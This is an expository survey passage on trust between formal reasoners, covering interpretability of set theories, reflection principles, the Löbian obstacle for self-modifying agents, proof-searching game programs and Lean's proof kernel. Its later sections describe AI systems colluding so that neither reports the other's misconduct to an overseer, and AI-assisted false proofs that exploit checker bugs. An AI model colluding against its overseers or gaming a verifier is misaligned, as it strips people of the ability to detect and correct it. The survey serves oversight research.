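1. GB has finitely many axioms, so ZF's proofs of their translations use only finitely many axioms of ZF. Some finite part of ZF, say ZF|k, therefore interprets GB.
2. ZF can verify this, so it proves Con(ZF|k) → Con(GB).
3. ZF proves Con(ZF|k). By a theorem known as the reflection theorem, ZF proves that there is a set in which these finitely many axioms are all true, so they cannot lead to a contradiction.
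4. ZF therefore proves Con(GB). Since Con(GB) implies Con(ZF), ZF proves its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem.

*Set Theory for Verification* uses the same reasoning to show that no finite list of axioms yields all the theorems of ZF. *Variations on a Visserian Theme* (2017) outlines how the argument also applies to PA and ACA₀, a theory with finitely many axioms that adds sets of numbers to PA. The argument's third step holds for a broad class of theories. *Set theory with a proper class of indiscernibles* (2020) attributes to Richard Montague the theorem that every sequential theory with full induction proves that each of its finite parts is consistent.

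### Why GB can define truth for ZF but not prove ZF consistent

By conservation and Gödel's second theorem, GB cannot prove Con(ZF) about its usual numbers. In 1950, however, Mostowski found a formula True(x) such that, for every statement A about sets,

GB ⊢ A ↔ True(⌜A⌝).

GB cannot prove ZF consistent by proving that ZF's axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, because of how True(x) is defined. Let the depth of a formula be the number of levels in its construction from the simplest formulas. Here, call a number k manageable if some class correctly sorts all statements of depth up to k into true and false. True(⌜A⌝) means that one of these classes puts A among the true statements.

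GB proves that 0 is manageable. It also proves that if k is manageable, so is k + 1, because the truth of a statement depends on the truth of simpler ones. To conclude that every number is manageable, GB would need induction for a property that quantifies over classes, and it has no such axiom. Enayat shows that GB, if consistent, cannot prove this conclusion.

GB proves that no manageable number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a result that Enayat attributes to Robert Solovay. Every formula in a proof has a smaller code than the proof, so if the proof's code is manageable, a single class determines whether each line is true. GB has induction for properties defined from a single class, so it can show that every line is true and therefore that the last line is not a contradiction.

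Joosten and Visser observed that GB can prove, refute or leave open Con(ZF), depending on which objects count as numbers. GB proves Con(ZF) for a cut of manageable numbers. For the usual numbers, it doesn't prove Con(ZF), and it refutes Con(ZF) only if ZF does. GB refutes Con(ZF) for the numbers in its simulation of GB + ¬Con(GB). Since Con(ZF) implies Con(GB), the simulated theory proves ¬Con(ZF), so GB proves the translation of ¬Con(ZF).

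### Friedman's characterisation

The proof that GB is consistent relative to ZF uses superexponentiation. Relative consistency proofs that use weaker principles are closer to interpretations, and Harvey Friedman found an exact correspondence between the two for sequential theories with finitely many axioms.

His characterisation depends on a restricted kind of consistency. Call a proof direct if it contains no detours, so that each formula in it comes from some part of an axiom or of the conclusion. Let Con_d(A) state that no direct proof derives a contradiction from A. Let EA be the theory IΔ₀ with an axiom that ordinary exponentiation has a value for every number. If A and B are sequential theories with finitely many axioms, then

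A ▷ B if and only if EA ⊢ Con_d(A) → Con_d(B).

Every proof has a direct version, but removing the detours can make it superexponentially longer. EA cannot prove that these longer proofs always exist, so in EA, Con_d(A) may be weaker than Con(A). IΔ₀ + Supexp proves that the two are equivalent.

Suppose first that A interprets B. The interpretation turns a direct proof of a contradiction in B into a proof in A that may contain detours of at most a fixed complexity. Removing these detours takes a fixed number of exponentiations, which EA can carry out. Conversely, suppose that EA proves the implication. For some cut of its numbers, A proves that its own axioms have no direct proof of a contradiction, much as GB does for ZF with the manageable numbers. The implication then lets A prove the same about B for a smaller cut. Carrying out Henkin's construction in a cut then gives an interpretation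 of B.

For theories of this kind, an interpretation exists exactly when a weak theory can prove a restricted form of relative consistency. Since no finite part of ZF interprets GB, EA does not prove Con_d(ZF|k) → Con_d(GB) for any k.

### Two ways to compare strength

Logicians rank theories by consistency strength and by interpretability strength. A theory U has at most the consistency strength of a theory T if a base theory proves Con(T) → Con(U), and at most the interpretability strength of T if T interprets U. The two rankings can differ. Hamkins (2022) points out in *Nonlinearity and Illfoundedness in the Hierarchy of Large Cardinal Consistency Strength* that ZFC and GBC (Gödel–Bernays set theory with choice) have the same consistency strength, but ZFC cannot interpret GBC.

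A similar example uses J. Barkley Rosser's sentence ρ, which states that for every proof of ρ in PA, there is a proof of ¬ρ with a smaller code. Suppose that PA is consistent but proves ¬ρ. Then PA has no proof of ρ, and it can prove that no number smaller than the code of its proof of ¬ρ codes a proof of ρ. It can therefore prove that any proof of ρ would have a larger code than this proof of ¬ρ. This implies ρ, so PA proves both ρ and ¬ρ, contradicting its consistency. PA can formalise this argument, so it proves Con(PA) → Con(PA + ρ), and the two theories have equal consistency strength. But ρ is a universal claim that PA does not prove, so by the Orey–Hájek characterisation PA cannot simulate PA + ρ.

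The rankings can also differ in the opposite direction. If ZF is consistent, PA simulates the earlier theory whose extra axioms each state, for one number n, that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. But PA cannot prove that if PA is consistent, that theory is too. Consistency strength depends on how one describes a theory's axioms as well as on what they imply.

Consistency strength also depends on the base theory. ZF proves Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on, so all these extensions of PA have the same consistency strength with ZF as the base theory, but different strengths with PA as the base theory.

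The two rankings usually agree for theories that mathematicians have proposed for their own sake. Sean Walsh (2014), in *Comparing Peano Arithmetic, Basic Law V, and Hume's Principle*, notes that one of the few known ways to show that one theory has strictly greater interpretability strength than another is to show that the first proves the second consistent. Many set theorists also hold that natural theories always fall into a single line by consistency strength, but Hamkins disputes this and proposes counterexamples that he considers natural. It is undisputed that some artificial theories don't fall into a single line. For example, there is a sentence η such that PA cannot prove either of PA + η and PA + ¬η consistent relative to the other.

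### The cost of converting proofs

When a theory with finitely many axioms can be interpreted in another theory, converting its proofs into proofs in the other theory takes little computation. A conservation result may guarantee that a converted proof exists, but the proof may be too long to be practical.

GB and ZF show how large the difference can be. Let h(1) = 2 and h(n + 1) = 2^h(n). The first four values are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has 19,729 digits. If ZF is consistent, then for each n it proves that no ZF proof of at most h(n) symbols derives a contradiction. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest ZF proofs of these statements grows at least as fast as some fixed power of h(n). In GB, the length grows no faster than a power of n. The GB proofs use the fact that no manageable number codes a contradiction in ZF, then give a short proof that a number large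 enough to cover all ZF proofs of at most h(n) symbols is manageable. The increase in length from GB to ZF is non-elementary, which means no fixed number of exponentiations bounds it.

Some conservation results do come with a fast way to convert proofs. A theory is feasibly reducible to PA if a program can convert its proofs of arithmetical statements into PA proofs in polynomial time. Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło proved this in *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) for a theory that adds a truth predicate to PA. The added axioms state how the truth of a sentence depends on the truth of its parts, but the theory has no induction axioms for the new predicate. If an axiom stating that all of PA's induction axioms are true is added, the theory is still conservative over PA, but some arithmetical statements then have proofs superexponentially shorter than their shortest proofs in PA. PA can interpret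 the truth theory without the extra axiom, but not with it.

### What an overseer gains

Applying these results to oversight is an inference. Suppose an overseer reasons in T and a system reasons in U, where T contains PA and proves Con(T) → Con(U). If the overseer also accepts Con(T), it can conclude that the system is consistent. If U contains basic arithmetic, the overseer can then accept every universal claim the system proves, without translating the system's other concepts.

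A system's consistency gives no such support to its existence claims, but a conservation result can support some of them. For instance, an overseer reasoning in PRA can convert a WKL₀ proof that a program halts on every input into a PRA proof of the same claim.

The overseer cannot prove its own consistency, so it has to assume it. Eastaugh discusses an objection by John Burgess that depends on this point. If a finitary reasoner receives a proof in WKL₀ of a universal claim P, it can use Sieg's function to convert it into a proof in PRA, check that proof and accept P. But this does not justify accepting all of WKL₀'s universal claims in advance. PRA proves "if WKL₀ proves P, then PRA proves P", but to conclude P the reasoner also needs "if PRA proves P, then P". When P is 0 = 1, that assumption is equivalent to Con(PRA), which PRA does not prove. An overseer in this position could approve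 the system's universal claims one at a time but could not approve them all in advance.

An overseer may be unable in practice to approve claims one at a time if the converted proofs are too long. An overseer that reasons in ZF might receive a short proof in GB of a universal claim P whose shortest proof in ZF is too long for any computer to store. If the overseer accepts Con(ZF), it can infer Con(GB), verify from the short proof that GB proves P, and conclude that P is true. Its whole argument is at most polynomially longer than the proof it received.

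## Trusting what another reasoner proves

An overseer that accepts a claim because a system has proved it takes a step from "U proves A" to "A". The assumption behind this step is a reflection principle. For a theory U and a statement A, it has the form

Prov_U(⌜A⌝) → A.

T trusts U for a class of statements if, for every statement A in the class, T proves or assumes the reflection principle "if U proves A, then A". A theory can simulate another without trusting it. For example, every theory simulates itself by translating each sentence as itself. But by Löb's theorem, a theory that contains PA proves the reflection principle for its own proofs of A only if it already proves A. If the theory is consistent, it doesn't prove every statement, so it doesn't trust itself for all statements.

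### What an overseer has to assume

Suppose T and U share a language, and T proves the reflection principle for every statement U might prove. If U proves A, some number codes the proof, and T can confirm by calculation that it does. T can then infer A, so T proves every theorem of U. T also proves Con(U), because the reflection principle for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(U). If U is consistent, it cannot prove Con(U), so T is strictly stronger than U.

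We can infer that an overseer could prove a system fully trustworthy only if it could already prove everything the system can, and more. This is discouraging for oversight, because a weaker overseer has to assume some of the system's trustworthiness without proof.

For universal claims, it is enough to assume that U is consistent. If U contains PA and proves a false universal claim P, it also proves that some particular number is a counterexample, and so contradicts itself. PA can carry out this argument:

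PA ⊢ Con(U) → (Prov_U(⌜P⌝) → P).

Conversely, 0 = 1 counts as a trivial universal claim, so trusting U's universal claims includes assuming Con(U). The two assumptions are equivalent.

Trusting existence claims requires a stronger assumption than Con(PA). Suppose PA + Con(PA) proved the reflection principle for PA's existence claims. One of these claims is ¬Con(PA), so the theory would prove that if PA proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA) is true. The theory has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it could conclude that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA). But this means that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, which the theory cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem.

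### An agent that acts only on proofs

The best-known attempt to apply these facts to AI concerns systems that modify themselves. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles.

An agent that builds a more intelligent successor has the same problem as an overseer. If it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. MIRI's 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. The agent's trust therefore has to rest on general facts about how the successor reasons. LessWrong's entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they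 knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a design that separates finding a good action from approving it. The agent makes an observation and then chooses an action, using three components:

- a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing;
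- a suggester, which is intelligent but not fully trusted, and which may propose another action together with a proof, in a theory T, that its expected utility is at least that of the default;
- a verifier, which checks the proof.

The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. If T's theorems are true, the agent's expected utility is never lower than the fallback policy's, whatever the suggester's motives. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has a proof that the rewrite is useful.

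Now suppose that the suggested action is to replace the agent with a successor of the same design, which has its own suggester and fallback policy and checks proofs in a theory T′. The agent could try to justify the replacement as follows:

1. The successor's fallback policy does at least as well as the agent's current default.
2. Whatever the successor observes, it either takes its own default action or has a proof in T′ that the action it takes is at least as good.
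3. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good, it is.
4. The successor therefore does at least as well as its fallback policy, and so at least as well as the agent's current default.

Step 1 is an assumption about the environment, and the agent can prove step 2 by reading the successor's code. The argument respects the Vingean principle, because it never mentions a particular future action. Step 3 is a reflection principle. It has to cover all observations and actions at once, so T must prove

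∀n (Prov_T′(⌜φ(n)⌝) → φ(n)),

where φ(n) states that the action with code n is at least as good as the default.

### The Löbian obstacle

If T′ is the same theory as T, step 3 is obvious to a programmer who believes that T is sound, but by Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T proves φ(n) for every n. Every possible action would then be at least as good as the successor's default, so the fallback policy would be the worst policy. An agent that reasons in a standard theory such as ZFC therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

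The obstacle is the same however intelligent the successor is. A slow copy of the agent is as hard to approve as a fast one, because both use T. The agent can approve a successor whose theory T′ is weaker in the relevant respect. If T′ is consistent and the agent trusts it, then T proves Con(T′) but T′ does not.

A theory's axioms can refer to the theory itself, so a theory can include the missing principle about its own proofs as an axiom. A theory that does so is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also describe the procrastination paradox, a problem with this much self-trust that does not depend on the details of formal proof. An agent wants someone to press a button, but does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and be in the same position at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the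 button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent may do nothing now. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot justify the delay, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the paradox.

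A further problem is that the Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite would be strictly better than its fallback of continuing unchanged, but it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the unchanged machine might happen to find a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy and adopt it. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

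### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to let each version use a weaker theory than the one before. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh successor uses T₀ and cannot justify another in this way.

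Adding a reflection principle to a theory also means accepting a stronger assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented the principle "if A is provable, then A" in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They had to assume a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. This let them build, inside HOL4's logic, a structure in which everything the logic proves is true. They then showed how to ensure that a statement means the same thing inside the structure as outside it.

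The number of rewrites can be unlimited if the agent needs to trust only universal claims. In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent, and so trusts its universal claims. The following version assumes that ZF is consistent. Let C(0) be a trivial truth, and let C(k + 1) state that PA + C(k) is consistent. Thus C(1) is Con(PA), and C(2) is Con(PA + Con(PA)). Let Tₙ be PA with one extra axiom:

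if m is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF, and m ≥ n, then C(m − n).

There is no such m, so every one of these axioms is true. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases:

- If ZF is consistent, then so is Tₙ₊₁, because ZF proves C(k) for all k and therefore proves Tₙ₊₁'s axioms.
- If ZF is inconsistent, let m be the smallest code of a contradiction. Tₙ can check by calculation that m is larger than n, so its extra axiom gives C(m − n). This means that PA + C(m − n − 1) is consistent. That theory can calculate that m is the smallest code, and so proves the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁. Therefore Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

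Each theory lacks a theorem of the one before it, but none is weaker than PA. The countdown never ends because its starting number does not exist. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls two constructions with this property clever but notes that they "have a nonstandard flavor".

The claim that the AI never destroys the world is a universal claim, so this kind of trust covers it. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total future rewards can also be written as a universal claim, provided that later rewards count for less and the relevant quantities are computable. This kind of trust does not cover the goal in the procrastination paradox, that somebody press the button at some time, because that is an existence claim.

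### Keeping trust outside the theory

Another response is to drop the requirement that T prove its own soundness. An agent that acts on its own proofs in T already assumes, without proof, that their conclusions are true of the world. It could extend the same assumption to proofs in T from any other source.

This is a good reason to accept proofs from others. The agent can ask a faster assistant to prove a hard theorem and then check the proof. The assistant's beliefs don't matter, and its other reasoning may be inconsistent, so long as its proof in T is valid.

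But it does not let the agent approve a successor, because step 3 of the justification has to appear inside a proof. If the agent's confidence in T remains outside the theory, its proofs are the same as before and the obstacle remains. If the agent adds the reflection principle for T as an axiom, it reasons in a stronger theory, which has a reflection principle for T but not for itself. The agent could then approve successors that use T, but not successors that also use the new axiom.

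*Paradoxes of rational agency* notes that it is easier for an agent to accept another agent's judgement that a particular action is justified than to affirm in advance every such judgement the other might make. Letting the second agent think but not act turns the harder problem into the easier one. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

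Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies a similar restriction to programming languages whose programs can change how the language works. An untrusted proposer, such as a language model, submits a change with evidence that it is acceptable, and a small trusted "gate" checks the evidence. In Amin's main example, the gate requires a machine-checked proof that a change adds new behaviour without altering existing behaviour. It accepts a rule that treats a number in function position as multiplication by that number, so (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

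The arrangement resembles the suggester–verifier design, although Amin does not make the comparison. A gate's criteria can change, but only through another gate one level up. We can infer that no gate has to prove its own reliability, but also that nothing else in the system justifies the trust placed in the highest gate in use.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for a solution in the logic of belief. Löb's three conditions on provability have counterparts for belief: the agent believes everything the logic proves; if it believes an implication and its premise, it believes the conclusion; and if it believes something, it believes that it believes it. If the agent can also reason about sentences that refer to its own beliefs, Löb's theorem holds for its beliefs.

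The standard logic of belief meets all three conditions and also assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that adding self-reference makes it inconsistent. The logic proves B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because it assumes that B(0 = 1) is false. The agent therefore believes this implication, and by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the assumption. The standard logics of knowledge fail similarly, because they assume that whatever an agent knows is true.

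Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid the theorem. A logic that allows self-reference and assumes that beliefs are consistent can keep the first two conditions only by dropping the third. Its agents can then believe something without believing that they believe it. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory containing PA cannot drop the third condition, because provability in such a theory satisfies all of Löb's conditions.

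### Tiling theorems for agents that use probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proof, so it might not apply to an agent that relies on probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any agent would trust its successors. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system the same year, and Fallenstein found that it was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. By 2019, according to Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as agents that seek an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

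In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define trust without referring to proofs. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. This definition also applies when a human is deciding whether to trust an AI system. A set of properties tiles if agents that have them are not motivated to change them over time.

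Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and considers only what it can still gain will refuse to pay, even though before the toss it would have wanted to modify itself to pay. A UDT agent pays without being modified.

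The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy (an action for every possible observation) in a single step. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. In a fair world the two have equal expected utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

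Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". Since one calculation settles every action in advance, there is no later decision for the agent to trust. They add that a powerful agent could not feasibly choose its whole policy at once.

UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, so it is uncertain about its own other choices and can coordinate poorly. Suppose the agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory erased in between. It knows which attempt it is on, and it receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. To exclude such cases, the second theorem adds the coordination assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately.

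To prove the theorem, suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers some self-modifying action. Fairness implies that a policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification is equally good. The coordination assumption then implies that this policy's action in the current situation looks at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem too, because the agent's trust comes from what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, rather than from any feature of how it makes them.

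Their third theorem comes closer to the Vingean principle. In it, the agent knows that its decision rule will select its other actions, but not which actions those will be. The theorem requires that each self-modification change only one response and not trigger further modifications. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its own best choice as accurately as if it knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move.

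A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens the requirement about estimates. If the agent underestimates the value of its best choice by at most ε, no self-modification looks better to it by more than ε. For an agent that learns from experience, the average error shrinks towards zero over time under further assumptions, such as that the agent keeps trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. The theorem still assumes that the agent and its successor share the same estimates. The manuscript leaves open the case where the successor does its own learning, which is closest to an overseer judging a separate system.

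In a discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join this research, Demski reported losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. Demski would now rather use probabilities to prove safety properties of a whole system than have an agent prove each action safe. Some recent work on self-improving AI also gives up on full certification. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Löbian obstacle as a reason to settle for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that must verify each proposed modification. Separately, it describes how an agent's true performance can decline, without any change in its goals, if the score it optimises is only a proxy for the real objective.

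### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can help when two reasoners each have to predict the other. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In open-source game theory, the players submit programs that can read each other's source code before they act.

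A program could simulate its opponent to predict the opponent's move. But if the opponent does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither simulation finishes. A program can avoid this by cooperating only with opponents whose code is identical to its own, as Moshe Tennenholtz's CliqueBot does. However, it will then defect against a program that behaves the same way if their code differs by a single character.

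*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search for proofs about each other. Its main example is DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which comes from earlier work by Andrew Critch and colleagues. DupocBot looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search always ends because only finitely many texts are that short.

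It might seem that DupocBot would defect against a copy of itself, since each copy would need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on. Critch and colleagues showed that if k is large enough, both copies cooperate. Let C be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, and write □ₖC for "C has a proof of at most k characters". DupocBot's code guarantees that □ₖC → C. If there were no limit on length, C would follow at once by Löb's theorem. With the limit, the argument runs roughly as follows:

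1. Choose a limit j well below k, and construct a sentence B that is equivalent to □ⱼB → C.
2. Suppose that B has a proof of at most j characters. Checking this proof step by step gives a longer proof, of the statement □ⱼB. The two proofs together yield C, and if j is small enough compared with k, the result has at most k characters. So □ₖC holds, and by DupocBot's code, so does C.
3. Step 2 proves □ⱼB → C, which is equivalent to B. This proof mentions j and k only as numerals, so its length grows roughly with their number of digits. If k is large, the proof of B has at most j characters.
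4. By step 2, C then has a proof of at most k characters. Both copies find a proof and cooperate.

The proof system only has to prove one instance of a reflection principle, □ₖC → C, which DupocBot's code makes true. It does not have to prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem applies equally well to a harmful rule. Critch and colleagues also considered CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two copies of CupodBot playing each other find such proofs and defect.

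DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proof system is sound, so whenever DupocBot finds such a proof, the opponent does cooperate, and no program can exploit DupocBot by defecting while DupocBot cooperates. They specify the proof system in full and formalise the theory in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs. They also settle what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which had been an open problem.

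Real systems rarely have full access to each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a probability distribution over the opponents they might face. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency let programs sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when more successful programs became more common over time.

Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in these games to model collusion between AI systems. An overseer may depend on two systems to report each other's misconduct. If each gains by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means that neither reports misconduct to the overseer. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers of oversight protocols control how much the systems can learn about each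 other.

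## Checking a proof without simulating the prover

Anyone who can multiply can check that 8051 = 83 × 97. Whoever found the factors may have tried one divisor after another, noticed that 8051 = 90² − 7², or guessed. The check is the same in every case, and it is just as reliable if the finder is dishonest. The two factors are a certificate, meaning evidence that one can check mechanically without knowing how it was found.

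The claim that 8051 has a factor between 1 and itself is an existence claim. The certificate for a true existence claim can be a number that meets the claim's condition, but the certificate for a universal claim has to be a proof.

### From statement to verdict

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The one that mathematicians have taken up most widely is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Slides by de Moura include a small example, the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. Its path through Lean has four stages:

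1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language. "n is odd" means that there is a number k with n = 2k + 1, and the theorem is that if n is odd, so is n · n.
2. A person, a search program or a language model supplies a proof. If n = 2k + 1, then n · n = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so the number needed for n · n is 2k² + 2k. The prover usually writes short instructions, which other parts of Lean expand into a complete proof with every step explicit.
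3. A small program called the kernel checks the complete proof. In Lean's logic a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that a program returns the kind of data it should. Here the proof must be a function. Given any k and a proof that n = 2k + 1, it must return a number m and a proof that n · n = 2m + 1.
4. The kernel adds the theorem to Lean's library of established facts or reports an error. It would report an error if the prover had offered k² in place of 2k² + 2k.

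The kernel has no information about how the prover arrived at 2k² + 2k, and doesn't need any. The overseer therefore needs no translation of the prover's language, no proof that the prover is consistent, and no reflection principle for its conclusions. The prover doesn't have to resemble a formal theory. The certificate only has to be a proof in a theory the overseer accepts.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can check every result they rely on. According to de Moura, Lean lets mathematicians work with people they have never met, who fill in missing parts of a large proof. Checking is also fast. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the kernel, running on a single thread of a laptop processor, took about 45 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the software it depends on.

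### The meaning of the statement

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a statement, and the overseer has to decide whether the statement is the one it wanted. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give an example that uses nothing beyond addition and multiplication:

for every a there is a b such that, for all c and d, neither a + b nor a + b + 2 equals (c + 2)(d + 2).

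This is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. To recognise it, a reader has to see that the products (c + 2)(d + 2) are exactly the composite numbers. If the author had mistakenly written b and b + 2 instead of a + b and a + b + 2, the statement would have a trivial proof, with b = 3 for every a, and the kernel would rightly accept it.

A statement can also be correct but cover too little. kirancodes (2026) tested lean-zip, a ZIP program with a correctness proof in Lean, using a tool that feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks. The tool found that a malicious 156-byte file could make Lean's supporting software write past the end of a block of memory, and it also found a way to disable lean-zip's archive reader. The theorems about lean-zip were correct but did not cover the parts that failed.

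### The checking program

Lean is designed so that an overseer has to trust only a small amount of code, called the kernel. Search programs and language models may make any number of mistakes, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Anyone can also write another kernel. Slides from Lean (2026) list several in different programming languages and note that disagreements between them expose bugs. The Lean Kernel Arena tests these kernels on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

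One such checker is Lean4Lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean so that people can also use Lean to prove that it follows the rules of Lean's logic. It takes about 30% longer than the standard kernel to check Mathlib. The attempt to prove it correct has already exposed a serious bug in Lean. Each expression stored a number, in a field of limited size, indicating whether it still contained variables. In an extremely deeply nested expression, the number overflowed and Lean continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". This made it possible to derive a contradiction. Carneiro found the bug by working out why he couldn't prove a lemma.

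Carneiro has proved the main checking functions correct, but not the parts that handle new declarations and inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its objects, as the natural numbers are built from zero and "plus one". In July 2026 a bug turned up in the standard kernel's treatment of these types. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and the kernel accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

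According to Lean's release notes, an independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a different bug in nanoda, since fixed. Using two checkers protects well against accidental errors but less well against a prover that searches for weaknesses in both, and AI systems can already help with such a search. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, helped Patrick Hulin find another kernel bug, which Lean fixed on 22 July. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was not vulnerable.

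A complete proof that Lean4Lean is correct would show that the program follows the rules of Lean's logic, but we would still have to trust that those rules never lead to a contradiction. The proof could not establish this without further assumptions, because Lean would then prove its own consistency.

### The logic behind the checker

Assessing whether Lean's logic is consistent requires another theory. In a 2019 master's thesis, Carneiro compared it with ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. His result, which he summarizes in an online discussion (Huỳnh and Carneiro, 2021), is that Lean is equiconsistent with ZFC plus, for each number n, an axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. This means that each theory is consistent if the other is. We call this set theory ZFC∞.

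An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets using ZFC's operations. The sets built below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy all of ZFC's axioms, so ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal proves Con(ZFC). Carneiro's proof uses these cardinals because Lean's types come in an endless series of levels, called universes, each containing the previous ones. The proof represents each universe by a set large enough to be closed under Lean's ways of building new types.

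The proof is about an earlier version of Lean. Carneiro points out that it no longer applies directly to Lean 4, whose kernel handles additional kinds of inductive type and has a new rule for when two structures are equal. Sebastian Ullrich has covered some of these changes, and Carneiro expects the main results to still hold under the new rule.

Equiconsistency alone does not justify believing Lean's theorems. As Bresolin and Mamino note, ZFC is equiconsistent with ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), and a proof in the second theory would persuade nobody. Consistency is enough for universal claims, but the twin prime conjecture is not one. It requires a suitable b to exist for each a, and a consistent theory could prove this even if it were false.

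Bresolin and Mamino close the gap for every statement about numbers and sets of numbers. Such a statement has a usual translation into set theory, where the numbers are certain finite sets, and a usual translation into Lean, where they form the type Nat. They prove that ZFC∞ proves the one exactly when Lean proves the other. The argument has two halves:

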